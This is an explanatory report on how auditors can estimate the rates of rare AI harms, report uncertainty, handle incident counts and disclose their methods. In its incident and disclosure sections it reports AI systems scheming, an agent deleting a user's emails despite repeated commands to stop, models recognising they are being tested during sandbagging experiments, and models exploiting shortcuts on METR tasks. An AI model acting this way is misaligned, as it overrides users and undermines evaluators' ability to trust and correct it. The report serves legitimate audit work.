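The uncertainties in the rate and the denominator combine as factors. Suppose an auditor believes with 95% confidence that the rate is within a factor of *a* of the estimate and the denominator within a factor of *b*. If the two errors are independent and roughly follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the total is within a factor of:

exp(√((ln *a*)² + (ln *b*)²))

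If the rate is known within a factor of 1.5 and the denominator within a factor of 2, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.2. The squared logarithms of the two factors are 0.164 and 0.480. Their sum is 0.645, its square root is 0.803, and exp(0.803) is about 2.2. An estimate of 100,000 harmful responses would therefore have a range of about 45,000 to 220,000.

Most of the combined uncertainty comes from the denominator. If the auditor drew enough samples to know the rate exactly, the combined uncertainty factor would fall only from 2.2 to 2. Learning the denominator to within a factor of 1.2 would instead reduce it to about 1.6.

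The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If they could share a cause, such as a log that overrepresents heavy users, they may push the total in the same direction. The auditor should then multiply the factors, which gives 3 instead of 2.2.

For Google's overviews, a share between 13.7% and 48% is within a factor of 1.9 of its middle value, about 26%. Oumi's sampling error is a factor of about 1.2. The error rate on real searches might also differ from the rate on SimpleQA. The size of that difference is a matter of judgment, but a factor of 3 seems reasonable. Together these give an estimate of about 13 million errors an hour, with a range of roughly 4 to 47 million, or a factor of 3.6 in either direction. Removing the sampling error would only reduce that factor to 3.5, so testing more SimpleQA questions would barely narrow the range.

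### Comparing systems on the same questions

An auditor can compare two systems on the same prompts without knowing the denominator. Oumi compared the older and newer overviews on 158 questions with usable results in both rounds. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported by their sources fell from 52% to 38%.

The 14-point fall is hard to attribute to chance, since the margin of error would be about 11 points even if the two rounds had used separate questions. The 5-point gain is less certain. The right test would compare how many questions went from wrong to right with how many went from right to wrong, but Webb does not give those numbers. Neither result depends on how many searches Google handles, though both could differ with another set of questions.

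### Borrowing someone else's logs

When a company won't share its logs, auditors can sometimes use conversations or browsing records that users have donated or made public, such as those in WildChat. Pew Research Center (2025) used browsing data from 900 US adults who agreed to share it, covering about 2.5 million page visits in March 2025.

Data like this could have given the Times a much better estimate. Suppose its reporters had drawn 1,000 searches at random from such a panel, found overviews on 180 of them, and judged 16 of those overviews wrong. Then 1.6% of all searches would have produced a wrong overview, with an exact interval of 0.9% to 2.6%. At 5 trillion searches a year, that is about 5 to 15 million errors an hour. The reporters would not have needed to guess the share of searches with overviews or to assume that SimpleQA resembles real use. (The true interval would be wider,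 because searches by the same person tend to be alike.)

The main weakness of donated logs is that people choose whether to donate. If people who discuss self-harm with a chatbot are half as likely to share their logs as everyone else, the donated logs will show about half the true rate. In general, the estimated share of users with a rare experience is about the true share multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' donation rates. Weighting the panel to match the population's age and sex corrects this only if willingness to donate depends on age and sex. An auditor could instead ask people who refused to donate a few questions about their use, or show how the estimate changes if the ratio is a half or a third.

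The logs can also omit some of what donors do. Pew's data excluded pages that require a login, which would rule out many chatbot conversations. Panels are also small for studying rare harms. If one user in 1,000 has a harmful conversation in a given month, 41% of random panels of 900 users would include none of those affected.

### Incident counts without exposure

Incident databases and collections of social media posts have harmful cases but no denominator. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems "scheming," which they define as covertly pursuing goals their users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behavior, such as openly ignoring instructions. They identified 698 separate incidents from 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. The count rose from 65 in the first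 month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9.

These incidents are useful evidence that certain failures happen outside the laboratory. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated commands to stop. But 319 incidents in a month can't be turned into a rate. If people used AI agents for 10 million sessions that month and posted 1% of the incidents, the rate would be about 3 in 1,000 sessions. With 1 billion sessions and 10% posted, it would be about 3 in a million.

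The trend has the same problem, because the monthly count is a product:

incidents counted = sessions × rate per session × share posted × share the search finds

If the number of sessions doubled, users became 1.75 times as likely to post what they saw, and the search found 1.4 times as large a share of the posts, the count would rise 4.9-fold with no change in the systems' behavior. The rise is highly statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

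Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for growing attention. Posts that passed their first screen for scheming rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, which makes it less likely that the increase was just more talk about AI. These comparisons don't account for growth in the use of agents, which can delete files and ignore commands in ways that ordinary chatbots can't. Several popular agent tools came out during those months. The researchers list wider use and changed reporting habits as possible explanations, and say they lack the denominator data to estimate how prone models are to scheme.

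The numerator is uncertain too. An AI model scored 183,420 screened posts from 0 to 9, and 895 scored 5 or more. The researchers merged duplicates among these, which left 698 incidents. Of those incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold above 5 would have left 182. If the model wrongly gave one irrelevant post in 1,000 a score of 5 or more, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms.

Some coverage ignored these limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* described a rising count as a rising tendency. A later count is also hard to interpret. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double June's number. If the researchers' method stayed the same, the monthly count fell by about half between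 March and June and then nearly doubled in July. AI systems' behavior could have changed that quickly, but so could people's posting habits or the search.

To estimate a trend in the rate, an auditor would have to measure how much people use these systems, or assume that use, reporting and detection stayed constant. Comparisons between products need similar assumptions. If product A has 100 reported incidents and product B has 50, but A has four times as many users, B's rate per user is twice as high, provided both groups are equally likely to report.

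### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from a list. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch and tag some, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. For incidents, two separate lists take the place of the two catches. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents, and m appear on both, the estimated total is:

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m

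Suppose one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The second list contains 15% of the incidents on the first. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, the total is 150/0.15, or 1,000.

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists. It works if the lists are independent, every incident is equally likely to appear on a given list, both lists cover the same fixed set of incidents, and the auditor can tell when two entries describe the same incident. Lists of AI incidents usually meet none of these conditions.

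The most obvious error arises because viral incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. Suppose there are 5,000 incidents, of which 200 go viral, and each list independently includes 60% of the viral ones and 2% of the others. Each list then has about 216 incidents, with 74 in common, and the formula gives a total of about 630. That is only about one-eighth of the true total, because nearly all the incidents in the overlap are viral ones. The underestimate is worse if the lists' compilers copy from each other or use the same news stories.

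Lists that specialize in different kinds of incidents make the estimated total too high. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news reports, contained only a small fraction of their 698 incidents. If a news-based list had 100 incidents and shared five with theirs, the estimated total would be about 14,000. If it shared only two, the estimate would be about 35,000. The small overlap could mean that there are many unseen incidents, or just that journalists and programmers on X notice different kinds of failure.

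Matching entries is difficult when lists use different definitions of an incident. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records a study of nearly 700 cases as a single entry in the organization's incident monitor. The monitor also has one entry for the estimated 3 million sexualized Grok images.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them. They still have to make an assumption about incidents that could never appear on any list, such as a harmful private conversation that the user never mentions to anyone. Even with a perfect estimate of the number of incidents, the auditor could not calculate a rate without knowing how often people used the system.

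The method is more promising within a single log. Two teams could search the same month of conversations for harmful responses, with the same written definition but unrelated search methods, and estimate from the overlap how many both had missed. The log would also supply the denominator, but an auditor with that much access could draw a random sample instead, which requires fewer assumptions.

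## What auditors should disclose

Missing information caused many of the disputes over these estimates. OpenAI gave no error rates for the classifier behind its mental health figures, and NewsGuard kept its full set of prompts private. Governments, companies and researchers have written guidance on what evaluators should report. Most of it covers tests of what a model can do, so auditors who estimate how often a system causes harm have to adapt it.

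### What the guidance covers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance, in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid overgeneralizing, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. Other governments' guidance still linked to the draft in July. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft on uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

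In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, asks evaluators to state their purpose, method, model version, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. If they used a model to judge the outputs, ISED also asks them to give that model's version and instructions, and to say how far people checked its labels.

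Government bodies from nine countries and the EU produced *Best Practice* through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that the document was complete. *Best Practice* covers the same ground as the Canadian post in more technical detail. For instance, it recommends that evaluators keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and record which provider served the model, because providers can run the same model with different settings.

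Developers have published their own guidance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state what claim they are testing, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they allowed and how they looked for distorted results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes how its member companies use outside assessors and says it is not prescribing standards.

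*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor could verify. An AAL-1 audit takes weeks and relies heavily on what the company says. AAL-2 takes months and includes internal documents and staff interviews. AAL-3 adds full access over several years, and AAL-4 is meant to catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

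| Guidance | On uncertainty | On rare harms |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Confidence intervals or standard errors | General advice on benchmarks |
| ISED | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | Nothing specific |
| International Network | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| OpenAI | Checks for distorted results, but no request for intervals | Low success rates can matter if attackers can afford to retry |
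| Frontier Model Forum | Openness about limits and uncertainty | Warns against treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence |
| Brundage and colleagues | A stated level of assurance | Lists what each level cannot detect |

None of this binds an outside auditor. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal duty, but it applies to developers, and signing it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must document external evaluations and keep detailed safety records for at least ten years.

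### Following the guidance and still misleading readers

Suppose an auditor finds 3 harmful outputs in a random sample of 10,000 and reports a rate of 0.03% with a standard error of 0.017%. That satisfies the guidance on uncertainty, but a reader who calculates the usual interval from those figures gets −0.004% to 0.064%. The exact interval is 0.006% to 0.088%. For rare harms, auditors should therefore publish the raw count and state which interval formula they used.

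ISED illustrates its advice with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. It describes this interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions. But as with any 95% interval, a repeat of the same size would land in that range only about 83% of the time.

The International Network recommends comparing a model judge with human labels on a representative sample. But at a harm rate of 0.03%, a sample of 500 outputs has an 86% chance of containing no harmful ones, so the auditor should also test the judge on known harmful outputs.

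Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit in which a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with new cyberattacks. Without the number of attempts, readers can't tell how reassuring this is. By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts with no successes would put the upper bound on the success rate at 1%, and 30,000 would put it at 0.01%. Auditors should report the confidence interval as well as the assurance level, because the level describes access and effort.

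Most watchdogs would not reach even AAL-1, which requires some non-public information and access to several versions of the model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Watchdogs without that access or budget can still list what their audits cannot detect, as Brundage and colleagues do for each kind of audit.

Reports of low rates should consider the expected cost of each success, as OpenAI recommends. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions 3 times in 10,000 and each try costs one cent, an attacker would need about 3,300 tries on average, at a cost of about $33. If each try took an hour of skilled work, the same success would take about 3,300 hours.

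OpenAI also wants evaluators to report whether the model showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found moderate or stronger signs of this in 52% of GPT-5.5's responses in one experiment on deliberate underperformance. A model that recognizes an audit may behave better than it does with users, which would make the audit underestimate how often users get harmful outputs. Auditors who can read the model's reasoning should report how often it mentions being tested, though a model can also recognize a test without mentioning it.

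### What to borrow from pollsters

Pollsters have faced most of these problems for decades. The ethics code of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, requires members to disclose who paid for a survey, the exact questions, the population, how they drew the sample, the dates and any weighting. They must also say whether the margin of error accounts for clustering and weighting. AAPOR can publicly censure members who break the code, but AI auditors have no equivalent body.

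These rules fill a gap in the AI guidance, which covers test questions at length but sampling frames only briefly. An auditor who samples a company's logs needs to disclose the same things as a pollster who samples a list of voters.

AAPOR is stricter about samples in which each person's chance of selection is unknown, such as volunteers for an online poll. Pollsters may publish a measure of precision for these only if they define it and describe the statistical model behind it, including how they checked the model's assumptions. AAPOR advises against calling this measure a "margin of error."

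Prompts that an auditor wrote are like volunteers in this respect, since nobody drew them at random from what users type. A watchdog that tests 60 invented prompts should not attach a margin of error to a claim about teenagers' conversations. It can publish an interval for the chatbot's average failure rate on those 60 prompts, because the chatbot's answers really do vary at random. Pollsters rarely have this option, as they can't ask someone the same question 100 times and get independent answers. (NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy is useful here, because it forces the auditor to say which one the interval describes.)

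AI audits also differ from polls in other ways, so AAPOR's list is a minimum for them. Auditors need to disclose which model version they tested, because a company can change a model overnight by updating it. They also need to disclose their judges' error rates, because someone has to judge whether each output was harmful, while pollsters can usually record an answer as given. Publishing some audit materials could help someone build a weapon, which is seldom a risk with a questionnaire. If auditors withhold material for safety, they need to say what they withheld.

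### Prompts that are too dangerous to publish

Other researchers need the prompts to check whether they were fair and to repeat the test. But publishing a prompt that bypasses safeguards also shows people how to bypass them. Published prompts can also end up in training data, and a model may then do well on them without being any safer. ISED warns that developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training examples, so an auditor may have to withhold a large share of the set.

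ISED proposes giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets a description of the prompts and of how the auditor made them, and perhaps some harmless imitations. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more, and the developer gets what it needs to fix the problem.

Withholding dangerous prompts is sensible, but safety can become an excuse for withholding others. Most prompts in an audit of political falsehoods or bad medical advice are harmless to publish, so safety is not a good reason to keep them private. An auditor who withholds prompts should say how many and why, report results separately for the published and withheld prompts, and let at least one independent researcher inspect the full set. The auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the prompt file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file) so that the researcher can later confirm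 that nobody swapped the prompts.

Withholding prompts from the public doesn't hide them from the developer, which receives every prompt sent to its servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. A watchdog using an ordinary account has no such promise, so it should assume its prompts are no longer secret after the first round.

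### Showing the developer first

If auditors show the developer their findings before publication, the developer may catch errors, such as testing the wrong version, misreading a setting or counting test accounts as users. If the audit found a dangerous flaw, advance notice also gives the developer time to fix it before others learn of it.

The company might use the time to delay publication, threaten a lawsuit or change only how it handles the prompts it has seen, as Bing appeared to do with NPR's prompts. After such a change, it could truthfully say that it could not reproduce the findings.

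Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct facts and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points, with its objections on the record, but the auditor would still decide what to conclude. Outside auditors could give the company the same chance to respond, with a fixed deadline such as ten working days. They should finish collecting data before they contact the company, keep dated records of every answer, and hold back some prompts for a retest. A dangerous flaw may justify waiting longer to publish the technical details, but usually not to disclose that the flaw exists.

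Auditors should also report any request for data that went unanswered. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. That may be fair when judging the company's openness, but it should not change the estimated harm rate, because a refusal is not evidence of whether the rate is 0.01% or 1%.

### Fixing the plan in advance

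In preregistration, researchers write down their plan before they see the results. The International Network calls this best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, the team also reviews and approves a draft of the report before it begins working with the model.

A plan written before sampling is especially valuable when counts are small. Suppose reviewers find 3 clearly harmful outputs and 6 borderline ones among 10,000. The rate is 0.03% if only the clearly harmful outputs count and 0.09% if the borderline ones count too, so an auditor who chooses the definition after seeing the outputs can triple the rate without altering any data. The plan should therefore specify the definition of harm, the harms to test, the sample size, when to stop sampling and the confidence interval formula.

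Publishing a test plan in advance warns the company, but the auditor can avoid this by filing the plan under embargo with a service that records the date. A more serious problem is that nobody can plan for an unexpected harm. Brundage and colleagues support preregistration but also consider loosely structured testing essential for finding new kinds of failure. Auditors can combine the two if they label any unexpected harms as exploratory findings and estimate their rate from a new sample.

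The International Network also recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts or settings do so on one set of test items and report results from another.

### Correcting a published figure

If an audit finds only three harmful outputs and one turns out to be mislabeled, the rate falls from 0.03% to 0.02% and the exact interval becomes 0.002% to 0.072%. The auditor should publish a correction because the reported rate fell by a third, even though the old and new intervals overlap almost entirely.

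A company has an incentive to challenge outputs that an auditor flagged as harmful, but not to point out harmful ones that reviewers missed. If the auditor rechecks only the challenged outputs, the estimate can only go down. A fairer review would mix the challenged outputs with the other flagged ones and a random sample of unflagged ones, then give them all to new reviewers who don't know which are disputed.

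A correct figure can also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions they depend on, such as a model version and its safety settings, and expire when those conditions change. For a published rate, a dated note is enough. The auditor should leave the old figure visible, since journalists and courts may already have quoted it, and say whether the new one results from a correction, a new model or a new method.

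An auditor who discards false alarms should publish the count before and after. OpenAI gives an example from METR, another evaluation group. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Because METR showed both numbers, readers could see how much the estimate depended on that judgment.

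### Writing a headline when the interval is wide

If the 10,000 outputs came from a log of 2 million, then finding 3 harmful ones implies about 600 in the log, with a range of about 120 to 1,750. An auditor could technically defend several different headline figures from this result.

"Chatbot gave 600 harmful answers" uses the best single estimate but sounds like a count. "Up to 1,750 harmful answers" is accurate about the upper limit but uses the most alarming number available. "More than 100 harmful answers" is less cautious than it looks, because the lower limit depends on all three cases and falls to about 50 if the company successfully disputes one. Advocates could still reasonably argue for using the lower limit, because readers will drop any range and should be left with a safe number.

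The safest headline reports the observed result, that 3 of 10,000 sampled responses were harmful. The next sentence can give the estimated total and its range. This headline may appeal less to editors, but the auditor won't have to retract it if a later sample suggests that the log contains 300 harmful answers. "Hundreds of harmful answers" is a reasonable compromise if the range follows immediately.

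### What developers owe in return

Auditors can't disclose facts that only the developer knows. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, criticized the usual practice, in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." Developers could greatly improve outside estimates by supplying usage totals, version logs and random samples.

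Companies could settle most arguments about denominators by publishing the number of responses, conversations and users each month, separately for their own apps and for other companies' software. They may object that competitors would learn from these figures, but they could reduce that concern by rounding the figures to the nearest 10% and publishing them three months late. The rounded figures would still be precise enough for nearly any estimate of a rare harm.

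A version log would list the dates of changes to the model and to the system around it. Brundage and colleagues point out that instructions, filters, tools and the rules for routing users between models can all change a system's behavior while the model stays the same. Suppose a company adds a filter halfway through an audit, and all three harmful outputs came before the change. Even if the filter had no effect, chance would put all three in the first half one time in eight, so the timing does not prove that the filter worked. Without the log, the auditor would not know to consider the filter at all. Charnock and colleagues add that outsiders need continued access to old versions to replicate a result.

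Random samples of real use would help most, but they raise the hardest privacy problems. Reviewers could read the records on the company's computers, with names removed, and take away only the counts. The company should first fix the list of eligible records and publish its length and digital fingerprint. The auditor would then supply the random numbers that select the sample, so that the company can't pick flattering records from the list. The company could still leave records off the list, so an auditor should also compare the list's length with the published usage totals.

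### Access to data and the risk of lawsuits

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this a legal duty for online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Eligible researchers, including some at nonprofits, can access public data. Researchers at recognized research organizations can also apply through a national regulator for private data. Both kinds of access are only for research on systemic risks in the EU.

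In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, in part by obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting that data themselves. The Act could therefore help someone count Grok's public images on X, including by requesting records of deleted posts. It doesn't automatically cover private conversations with a chatbot, because a chatbot is not necessarily a designated platform or search engine.

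Researchers can also face lawsuits over how they collected their data. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the group published reports on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the Center had violated X's terms by scraping posts and had improperly obtained data from a monitoring service. It sought damages for lost advertising. X didn't sue for defamation, so the case didn't depend on whether the reports were false. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed.

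Winning such a case still takes money and time, and a careful estimate offers little protection against a claim about scraping. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, may avoid the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. Researchers may also lose their accounts, because rules written to stop misuse often prohibit the prompts that safety tests need.

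Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbors that would protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and account suspensions. Researchers would have to follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and avoid misusing sensitive information. The protection would be limited, because a criminal could otherwise claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Companies could promise in their own terms not to retaliate against such testing, without waiting for legislation.

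Whether a safe harbor helps watchdogs would depend on its details. Tests with simulated teenagers require accounts with false ages, which probably break many services' rules, so the protection should explicitly cover test personas. The rules of engagement should be public, but they should not require auditors to identify their accounts in advance, because a company could then treat those accounts differently. If protection depends on following "established best practices," someone would first need to establish such practices for estimating rare harms.

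### A disclosure statement for 3 harmful outputs in 10,000

The statement below describes an invented audit in which a nonprofit studied one chatbot using a sample of the developer's logs. The last column shows which guidance supports each item. "Added" marks details that go beyond that guidance and matter especially for rare harms.

| Item | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | We estimated the share of the chatbot's responses in March that gave instructions for self-harm. | ISED, OpenAI |
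| Plan | We filed our definition, sample size and interval formula on February 20. We tested no other harms. | Brundage and colleagues, International Network; number of harms tested: added |
| Population and frame | The log holds 2,000,000 responses from the website and phone app. It omits deleted conversations and other companies' apps. | AAPOR |
| Sample | We drew a simple random sample of 10,000 responses. The developer fixed the list before we chose the random numbers. | AAPOR; order of steps: added |
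| System | The developer replaced the model on March 17. Two harmful responses came before the change and one after. | ISED, International Network; split by version: added |
| Result | We found 3 harmful responses, or 0.03%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval is 0.006% to 0.088%. | ISED, International Network; raw count and formula: added |
| Judges | One person read each response, and two others confirmed every flag. Readers caught 92 of 100 known harmful responses that we hid among the rest. | Description of judging: ISED; hidden test: added |
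| Total | The log contains an estimated 600 harmful responses, with a range of 120 to 1,750. Adjusting for missed cases raises the estimate to about 650 and the upper limit to about 1,900. | Added |
| Withheld material | We have not published the three conversations, which are private and contain dangerous instructions. A university team has inspected them. | ISED; outside inspection: added |
| Conflicts of interest | A children's charity paid for the audit. We take no money from AI companies, but one reader used to work for the developer. | ISED, Brundage and colleagues, AAPOR |
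| Developer's reply | The developer had ten working days to respond and disputed one case. New readers, who did not know which case was in dispute, upheld it. Without it, the rate would be 0.02%. | Right of reply: Brundage and colleagues; blind review and alternative rate: added |
| Limits | We can't estimate how many users saw harmful responses. The results may not apply to later versions. | ISED, Frontier Model Forum |
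| Corrections | We will list any changes here with their dates and keep the original figures visible. | Added |

The hidden test could overstate the readers' accuracy if the 100 known cases were unusually obvious, so the auditor should publish how it chose them. The AI guidance focuses on ties to developers, but a watchdog's donors may prefer an alarming result, so the conflict-of-interest entry also includes the charity.

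A press release could reduce the table to three sentences: "In a random sample of 10,000 of the chatbot's responses from March, 3 gave instructions for self-harm. That suggests about 600 such responses in the month's log, though the number could plausibly be from 120 to 1,750. The log does not include deleted conversations or conversations in other companies' apps."
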